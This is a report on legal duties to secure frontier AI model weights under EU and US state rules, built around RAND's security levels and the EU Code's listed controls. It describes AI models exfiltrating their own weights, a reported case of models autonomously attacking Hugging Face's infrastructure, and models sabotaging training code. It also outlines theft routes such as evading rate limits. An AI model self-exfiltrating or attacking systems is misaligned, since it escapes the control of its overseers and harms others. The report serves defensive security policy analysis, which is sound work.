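# Legal Duties to Secure AI Model Weights in Frontier AI Laws and Codes of Practice

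## Model weights, the harm from their theft, and the laws in outline

Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted rules on how developers of the most capable AI models protect those models' weights. Weights (the EU texts call them "model parameters") are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without its developer, so a single theft can give the thief a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The EU requires a level of protection, and a code of practice explains how to reach it. The three state laws mostly require developers to publish their security practices and follow them.

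### What a thief gets

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps turn the model's inputs into outputs. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Afterwards the numbers stay fixed, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. The software around the weights is short by comparison, and almost everything the model has learned is stored in the weights themselves.

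*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the study behind most later discussion of the subject. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These figures are for models that are now old, but running a stolen model still costs far less than making one. A follow-up RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with stolen research methods. A method is worth little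 to a thief who lacks the computers and engineers to use it, while a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

A developer cannot recover stolen weights or cancel them as it could a stolen password. Developers control misuse largely through their own servers, where they can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a model, but these measures don't affect a copy on someone else's machines. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but the new holder can train it further until it stops refusing. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

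The large size of model weights helps the defender. The biggest models' weights run to terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Transferring two terabytes out of a network at one megabyte per second would take 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. RAND chose to focus on protecting weights partly for this reason.

### Why developers may protect weights too little

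The usual argument for a legal duty to secure model weights is that their theft creates an externality, meaning that it harms people who had no say in how the weights were protected. Developers already have a commercial reason to guard their most valuable asset, but when they decide how much to spend on security, they weigh the spending against their own losses and need not consider anyone else's.

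Suppose, using made-up figures, that a set of controls costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the controls would save it an expected $20 million a year, so it has no commercial reason to buy them. If the same theft would also do $4 billion of damage to other people, the controls would save everyone together an expected $100 million a year, twice their cost, and the public would be worse off without them.

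The two interests may diverge most in the cases that worry governments most. A rival selling cheap access to a stolen model would take the developer's customers, so the developer has a strong reason to prevent that. But the developer might not lose any sales if an intelligence agency secretly used the model to find security flaws in other countries' software. SB 53 indicates the scale of harm that concerned legislators, since its definition of "catastrophic risk" starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

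RAND argues that letting each organisation define its own security needs is reasonable when it bears most of the losses itself, but becomes a problem when one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat affects everyone else. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes "powerful incentives in favor of little to no action beyond the status quo". Strong security slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it may fall behind one that does not.

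The externality argument does not show how large the shortfall is. Reputation matters to these companies, and some of the people who run them fear catastrophic misuse enough to spend more than profit alone would justify. Legal liability could also close part of the gap, although victims would have to trace their injuries to a stolen copy, and the damage might exceed what the developer could pay. Regulation can also do harm. A separate RAND study of seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. The externality argument is therefore a good reason to have some public rule on weight security, but it is much less help in choosing which one.

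### The attackers and RAND's five levels

SB 53 refers broadly to unauthorized modification or transfer of weights "by internal or external parties". External attackers include criminals, who might sell a model or extort its owner, and states, which have far more money and patience. Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders must gain. Contractors' access is another familiar route for attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to a third-party contractor. This was unauthorized use of the model, which is less serious than losing the weights.

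A newer concern is that a model could exfiltrate its own weights, meaning copy them out of the systems the developer controls. This is called self-exfiltration. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI then revealed that its own models had carried it out. Breaking into another company's systems differs from self-exfiltration but requires some of the same skills.

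To compare defences against such different attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of attacking a developer, and sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them. A system at each security level, from SL1 to SL5, can be expected to stop attacks in the corresponding category and all lower ones.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. An example is a hobbyist who fires off downloaded attack tools at random.
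- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals: one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. A freelance hacker trying a moderately careful attack on a developer would fall here.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The outside attacker is a team of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. The insider has much less money and much better access, like a disgruntled senior researcher.
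- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers: about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, with state backing. A foreign intelligence agency running one of its many routine operations is the typical case.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states: about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Picture a major power that has made stealing one particular model a national priority.

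The weaker wording at the highest levels is justified. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about what the first two levels require but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND lists sample controls for each level but says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The label "SL4" therefore indicates fairly clearly which attacker a developer hopes to stop, but it is a much less certain guide to whether a given set of defences would succeed.

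Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale. They kept the attacker categories and level definitions, renamed the original levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind a model). A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to put the top level into practice. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft would have developers keep weights in isolated enclaves, inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data can leave. It treats a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a form of insider threat, though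 this first version has no measures specific to that threat. It also covers tampering, which RAND's 2024 study left out. SB 53 deals with the modification of weights as well as their theft, and a high score on RAND's original scale is weak evidence of protection against modification.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, and *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also covers it. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report is stronger evidence than two anonymous sources. According to Faisal,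 the company wrote there that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

The defences needed to meet a security level also change over time. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study, warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The RAND study measured attackers by their number of people and their budget. If AI lets ten criminals do what once took a hundred specialists, defences that stopped criminals in 2024 may no longer stop them, even if the defences are unchanged.

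### The four instruments

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The security duty covers models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model should not be included. The provider's revenue does not affect the classification. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that signs can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") deals with weights.

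California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced much of the act, including its language about "reasonable" protections, so summaries written before then are out of date. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment adopted the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

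Illinois enacted the third law on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to the other two, except that it requires independent audits. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. As of early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force.

All three state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can fall under the European rules and outside all three state laws. In California the count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but the developer must itself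 have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a firm does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning someone else's very large model.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies must publish the security frameworks that cover weight protection. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the definition can include a small laboratory that belongs to a high-revenue group. It excludes a start-up that has raised billions from investors but had little revenue in that year, even if its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

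| Instrument | Date and status | Covered developers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024; general-purpose model duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| The Code | Published 10 July 2025 | Signatories with such models | European Commission, through its AI Office |
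| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); more duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
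| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

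## What "adequate" protection means in the European Union

The EU's binding rule on weight security is a single clause, Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act. It requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). The Act does not define "adequate", and the clause does not mention weights, attackers or particular controls.

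*Recital 114* and *Recital 115* give some guidance. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Under recital 114, the provider owes this protection whether it supplies the model alone or built into a product. Recital 115 lists the dangers to consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It gives securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as ways to provide protection. Protection should cover the model's whole lifecycle "if appropriate", so it can start well before release. The measures should also be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A provider with a more dangerous model therefore has to protect it better, but the recitals don't specify how much better.

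### What signing the Code changes

The Code fills in some of this detail for providers that choose to use it. Article 55(2), which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is good enough for this purpose. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

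The Code is not law. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the European Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed every measure and still protected its model inadequately. A signatory that departs from a measure has not automatically broken the Act, though it would need to explain the departure. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but Article 55 would continue to apply to it.

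A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a "gap analysis" against the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore has considerable influence over companies that reject it. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls it "something far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" than the voluntary framework it was supposed to be.

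Signatories also had more time to implement their commitments. The FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures as its example of what a company might not finish immediately after signing. The Commission promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. William Fry dates the end of this grace period to 2 August 2025, but that is when the duties began. According to the Commission's Q&A, enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

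### From "adequate" to "acceptable"

Commitment 6 of the Code repeats the Act's phrase about adequate protection and adds that the protection must keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

The criteria are mostly risk tiers. A tier describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one tier must describe something the model cannot yet do. The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must justify its criteria and include a safety margin that allows for someone getting around its defences.

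Adequacy therefore depends on the model, and defences that are adequate for one model can be inadequate for its successor, even if no attacker has become more capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's model would do €2 billion of damage if stolen and that the chance of theft is 1% a year. The expected damage is €20 million a year. If the next model could do €40 billion of damage, the same defences would leave an expected €400 million a year, and the company would have to cut the chance of theft to 0.05% to bring that back to €20 million. The Code doesn't require this calculation. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words.

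Measure 6.1 requires the signatory to set a Security Goal naming the attackers that its defences are intended to stop. In choosing them, the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. The measure doesn't specify how often the defences must succeed against these attackers, whereas RAND's levels give at least a rough indication with words such as "likely". Under the Code, how reliable the defences must be depends on Commitment 4 and the signatory's own view of acceptable risk. Neither a successful theft nor a year without one would prove whether the signatory had complied.

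Under Measure 6.2, the signatory puts in place "appropriate" mitigations that meet the goal, including those listed in an appendix. It may replace some of the listed controls with others that achieve the same objective. It may also introduce protections in stages as the model becomes more capable, so weights can have weaker defences early in training. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

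Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" loosely, as suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. They define best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to handle risk at a given time, so if all the leading companies had weak security, a company might try to defend its own by pointing to the others. This defence is harder to make because signatories recognise in the chapter's opening recitals that they will often need at least the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They can use something less advanced only if it conclusively rules out the systemic risk. "Often" leaves room for argument, but a company that relied on common practice alone would be in a weak position.

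### How low a developer can aim

A signatory sets its own Security Goal, but the goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", because the Code introduces these with "including", which its glossary defines as marking a minimum.

The glossary also describes the outside attacker as a non-state group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A signatory that aimed to stop only lone hackers would therefore fall short, no matter how harmless it thought its model was.

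The Code's definition of insider threats is broad. It covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have joined the company, as well as accidental leaks and AI models, including a model that exfiltrates itself. A company that vets its staff carefully but gives its own AI agents unrestricted access to the weights has not dealt with insider threats as the Code defines them.

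Signatories may find it harder to meet the Code's requirements for insiders than for outsiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its August 2026 risk report reportedly put "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards. The Code's definition has no exception for sophisticated insiders, and a senior researcher with a plan could easily count as one. Whether Anthropic's position conflicts with the Code depends on what it meant by "sophisticated" and on the Security Goal it has given the AI Office. But a signatory that excluded such people from its goal would appear to fall below the minimum.

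The floor may also apply to more companies than its drafters expected. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warn that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover hundreds of models. It is reasonable to ask Google to stop ten professionals with €1 million, but that is a lot to ask of a company with forty employees, and the Code's allowances for small firms mainly concern how much they must report. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one would help some of these companies, but not one with a strong closed model.

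### How the RAND minimum left the text

Earlier versions of the Code used RAND's scale directly. The first draft dealt with safety and security mitigations in one joint measure. Respondents asked for something more concrete, so the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, committed signatories to stopping well-resourced non-state actors and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged them to meet SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The drafters said they anticipated feedback on the level.

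The next version, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced on 11 March, had firmer wording. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, on terms set out in separate detailed measures. Four months later, the commitment no longer included a RAND level.

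| Version | Minimum protection | Role of RAND's scale | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Against well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | SL3 as the benchmark | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects them |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Against well-resourced non-state actors and insiders, human or AI | SL3 "or equivalent" as the minimum | SL4 or SL5 as higher goals, under detailed measures |
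| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Against a group comparable to ten professionals with up to €1 million, and insiders, human or AI | An example of guidance that a Model Report can refer to | Not named; the goal must include "other expected threat actors" |

The final Code dropped the SL3 label, but the outside attacker in its glossary is almost exactly the one that RAND uses for SL3, with the budget in euros rather than dollars. The Code also removed the third draft's explicit step up to SL4 and SL5. Measure 6.2 calls for "appropriate" security mitigations, whereas the third draft called for "state-of-the-art" ones.

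The chairs' statement does not explain the decision. It refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole, without mentioning the Security Goal. The constraints probably included the Commission's insistence that the Code cannot go beyond the Act, which requires only adequate protection. A commitment to reach SL5 in some circumstances would have been difficult to defend as a reading of "adequate", particularly when RAND believed that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A worry that SL3 was too demanding is a less likely explanation, since the Code still includes the SL3 attacker. Writing the attacker into the glossary also has the practical advantage that the Code's minimum doesn't change if RAND revises its scale.

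### Whether states are "expected" attackers

The final text does not name states as threat actors, but it does cover "other expected threat actors". The better reading of that phrase is that a signatory must plan for states if it has good reason to expect them to be a threat.

The drafting history supports this reading. The second draft only encouraged developers to prepare for the state attackers they expected, and "expected" in Measure 6.1 appears to come from that sentence. On this reading, the final Code is stricter than the second draft because it requires developers to include expected attackers in the goal. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and it would be strange to leave out the attackers with the most money and patience.

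A company could reply that the drafters deleted the words "state-level" from the draft. It could add that "expected" must mean expected by the signatory, because the Code uses "reasonably foreseeable" elsewhere for an objective test. The wording gives the second argument some support, but that reading would let a company escape the duty by declining to consider spies, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement to interpret the text by its purpose. A developer of one of the world's most capable models also could not credibly claim to expect no interest from foreign intelligence services.

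State operations range from the routine ones in RAND's SL4 to the top-priority ones in SL5, and a signatory could expect the former without expecting the latter. Measure 6.1 does not prevent it from writing a Security Goal that includes some state operations and openly excludes others. Commitment 4 would still apply, however. If a top-priority operation is plausible and would leave the risk unacceptable, excluding it from the goal does not make the risk acceptable.

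The same reasoning applies to criminals who become more capable than the glossary describes. A gang that uses AI to do the work of a hundred specialists is no longer comparable to ten professionals, so the minimum doesn't cover it, but it counts as another "expected" attacker once there is reason to expect such a gang.

The Code creates an awkward incentive for signatories to name only the minimum set of attackers in their security goal. A signatory that also names state attackers has to implement mitigations that meet that goal, and it can fail, so the minimum is easier to comply with. The AI Office could counter this incentive, since it sees the goal in the signatory's Model Report together with an account of how the defences meet it. Its influence will depend on whether it is willing to tell a company that its goal covers too few kinds of attacker.

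### A model that crosses a capability tier

Suppose a signatory sells a model that writes good software but cannot do research by itself. The company's Security Goal covers criminal groups and insiders, and its defences are a reasonable match for them. The company is now training a successor that may be able to do much of its AI research.

The non-profit evaluator METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the Code's third draft, shows how a company might decide how much security a model needs. A model reaches the sample's tier for automated AI research if it can roughly double the growth rate of effective computing power or replace entry-level researchers at a fraction of their cost. In one scenario, a top state attacker steals such a model to accelerate its own research for malicious purposes. The sample therefore calls for SL4 or higher before a company develops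 a model in this tier, compared with SL3 for its tiers on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. These levels are METR's illustration, and the Code does not prescribe them. METR (2025) later revised the sample to follow the final Code.

If our signatory has adopted METR's tier and levels, it should have to do much of the work before its model reaches that tier. Its safety and security framework must already describe, at a high level, the protections the tier calls for and estimate when the company will reach it. The company must also reassess the framework at least once a year after its first release, looking 12 months ahead. If it plans to train a model next spring that can do an AI researcher's job, it should therefore identify the security problem this year.

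During training, the company runs quick evaluations at points it has chosen in advance. If one indicates that the model will reach the tier in two months, the company must act before then, because Measure 4.2 also applies when the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. It has to revisit its Security Goal, which now needs to include at least some state attackers, and add defences to match. It must then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable with the new defences in place.

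Until the answer is yes, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model. The Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. This is especially important here because a company would probably use an automated researcher internally long before offering it to customers, and a thief could take the weights during those months too.

Now suppose the new defences will take nine months to build. With the tier two months away, the company is seven months short. It could pause the training run, keep the model below the tier, or look for ways to make a stolen copy less dangerous. Training the model to refuse requests would not achieve much, because a thief can undo it. For a tier on biological weapons, METR's sample suggests filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that a stolen copy would lack the knowledge too. It is much less clear what a company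 could leave out to make a model bad at AI research but good at everything else.

Nine months may be optimistic. METR noted in the original sample that security measures at SL4 and above did not exist yet, so a company that had written SL4 into its framework would have had to stop at that point. This gives companies a reason to set a weaker criterion, for example that SL3 plus close monitoring makes the risk acceptable. The Code does not forbid a signatory from weakening its criteria in this way, even when a new model is about to fail them. But the signatory must justify the new criteria, record how and why it changed them, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

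## The security controls listed in the European code

After choosing its Security Goal, a signatory must decide which protections to install. Appendix 4 of the Code lists 25, and none of the state laws describes weight security in as much detail. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter containing the list the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

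The appendix covers ordinary network security (4.1), protection of the weights (4.2), the software through which people and programs use the weights (4.3), insider threats (4.4), and testing and response (4.5).

### Objectives and substitutes

Each item pairs an objective with a control, a specific protection that should achieve it. For example, one objective is to reduce the risk of social engineering (tricking staff into handing over access), and its control is to filter email for suspicious links and attachments. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace any of the 25 controls, perhaps because its systems work differently, as long as the substitute achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies it in its Model Report. The AI Office may therefore first learn of the substitute when the model is about to go on sale, although the weights have needed protection since training.

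The Code doesn't specify how good a substitute has to be. Seven of the objectives are to prevent something, such as unauthorised access to the weights during use. Read literally, these objectives would rule out almost any substitute and most of the listed controls, since they can't stop every break-in. It makes more sense to compare the substitute with the control it replaces. The recitals by Samwald and colleagues support this reading, because they credit alternative methods with "equal or superior" results. But a signatory can't drop an objective, even one it considers unhelpful.

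### Training and storage

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect "unreleased" parameters. On the most natural reading, these include the weights of a model that a company sells access to through its own servers, because nobody outside the company can download them.

An outside attacker usually has to get into the company's ordinary network first. The company must therefore require strong passwords, stop staff from sharing accounts and devices, and keep guests on a separate network. It must use 802.1x, a standard that requires devices to prove their identity before joining the network, and "zero trust", a design in which being on the internal network doesn't by itself grant access to anything. It also needs email filtering, a policy on USB sticks and other removable media, and regular software updates to fix known security flaws.

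The Code requires companies to run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably obtain it. This addresses what RAND calls candidate placement, in which an adversary trains someone and helps them get a job at the target. A check at hiring does little about an employee who is bribed or threatened later, and the Code doesn't expressly require companies to repeat it. RAND's SL3 list does include repeat checks, with extensive screening every six months for people who can access the weights. The Code also requires training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Some evidence supports this training. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

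The Code requires a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds weights, because a training run leaves many copies behind. Developers save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), and researchers make copies for experiments. Forgotten copies may have weaker protection than the main one. RAND gives an example from outside AI, in which a laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held personal data on 17.5 million people.

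The registry is only an inventory, so a company could list a researcher's laptop in it and still comply with that item. Developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected this to become less common. RAND's SL2 list allows weights only on servers.

The company must also control access on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies the weights to an "unmanaged" device, presumably one the company doesn't administer, such as an engineer's personal hard drive. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second could store two terabytes in 33 minutes, so an alert helps little unless somebody acts on it quickly. The appendix requires a security team to respond to threats in a "timely" manner but gives no deadline.

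Encryption scrambles the weights so that a thief who gets the file can't read them without the key, a long secret number. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security, which means guessing the key could take up to 2^256 attempts. Even a 128-bit key would be too long to guess, because a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. A thief would do better to steal the key, so where the company stores it matters more than its exact length.

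The Code calls for storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that keeps other software from reading them. Many organisations instead use a central key management system, which RAND's SL2 list accepts. A signatory that did the same would depart from the listed control but could probably justify it, because the objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit, and a well-run central system can protect keys at least as well as a chip in each machine. The same argument would not justify leaving keys in an ordinary file.

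### Moving, running and deleting the model

The same encryption rule applies when the company sends weights between data centres, in case someone taps the line or steals a drive on the way.

To run the model, the company has to decrypt the weights. It may do so only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A readable copy written to disk could survive a crash and still be there years later when the company disposed of the disk.

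Weights in memory are still exposed while the model runs. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let a malicious program read another program's data from the memory of some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. RAND notes that this data might include model weights.

The Code's control for this stage is confidential computing. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators shouldn't be able to read. The environment must also be "attested", meaning that the hardware produces a signed record of the code it is running, which the company can check before releasing the decryption key.

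RAND found an overwhelming consensus among its experts that confidential computing was important, but warned in 2024 that the GPU versions might not be ready for production. It also set two conditions that the Code lacks. The computing environment must resist physical attacks, which the GPU versions did not do at the time, and it may run only audited code that outputs only the model's responses. Without the second condition, a company could attest a program that outputs the weights.

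Physical access gives an attacker other options. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device. The company must allow only people who need to be there into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and must regularly inspect these sites for intruders and unauthorised devices. Since this company rents its data centre, it would have to arrange much of this through its contract with the owner.

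Most employees never need the weights file itself, because they use interfaces, meaning software that runs or adjusts the model for them. The company must explicitly authorise every person and program with interface access. It must enforce these limits with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, as well as a password. It must also review the authorisations at least every six months. The reviews should catch accounts that are no longer needed because a person has changed jobs or a program is no longer used. An attacker could take over such an account, which could still last almost six months before the next review.

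The Code also requires companies to have the interfaces reviewed for flaws. RAND describes code that returns a single weight on request, which looks harmless but lets an engineer collect all the weights by running it repeatedly. The Code accepts an automated review if it is at least as strict as the best automated review the company uses for other sensitive code, so the standard is low for a company whose other reviews are lax.

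Output rate limiting caps how much data can leave through an interface in a given time. In one of RAND's examples, a server is limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. A thief might first reduce the precision of the weights, which can shrink them to a quarter of their size and still leave a decent model, but copying them would still take about 71 years. The Code sets no figure and mentions rate limiting only as one way to harden an interface. A cap of one gigabyte a second would also be a rate limit, but it would barely slow a thief, so it would fail the objective of reducing the risk of exfiltration.

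The company must limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces, but the Code again gives no number. RAND's SL3 list allows 50 people direct access to the weights on an isolated network and lets 20 make copies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary.

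The company must keep protecting the weights after it stops selling the model, until it publishes or securely deletes them. Appendix 4 has no control for deletion, and the Code's glossary doesn't define "securely". The registry at least shows which copies to destroy, and if every copy is encrypted, destroying the keys makes them all unreadable. A forgotten, unencrypted copy would survive, and strictly speaking the company would still have to protect it.

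### Protection against the model itself

Appendix 4.4 treats models as possible insiders. Signatories must protect against exfiltration and sabotage by models, so a company that relies on the Code can't leave self-exfiltration to future research. The listed control is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a model can run code without reaching the company's other systems. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines exfiltration broadly enough to include accessing weights in secure storage as well as transferring them. A model that opened the weights file without permission could therefore count as exfiltrating the weights, even if it sent nothing out.

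The objective here is to reduce the risk, which is weaker than the objective of preventing copying to unmanaged devices. The weaker wording is realistic because a company that uses a model to write software or run experiments has to connect it to some internal systems, and each connection makes the sandbox less complete. Some of the other controls also help. The authorisation rule covers software as well as people, so the company has to decide which AI agents may use the weights, and a rate limit slows down a model as much as a human thief.

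The appendix lists only one control against sabotage, which is to check the training data for signs of tampering. This could detect examples that someone planted to make the model misbehave. But a model that writes training software could do damage without changing the data. A signatory that lets models do this work would probably need to review their code as well, because its Security Goal has to cover insider threats from AI.

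### How firm the list is

The words "as appropriate" qualify five of the 25 controls: encryption, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming (attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Under the Code's definition of "appropriate", a signatory can't skip these controls merely because they are expensive, but the signatory is the first to judge what is necessary.

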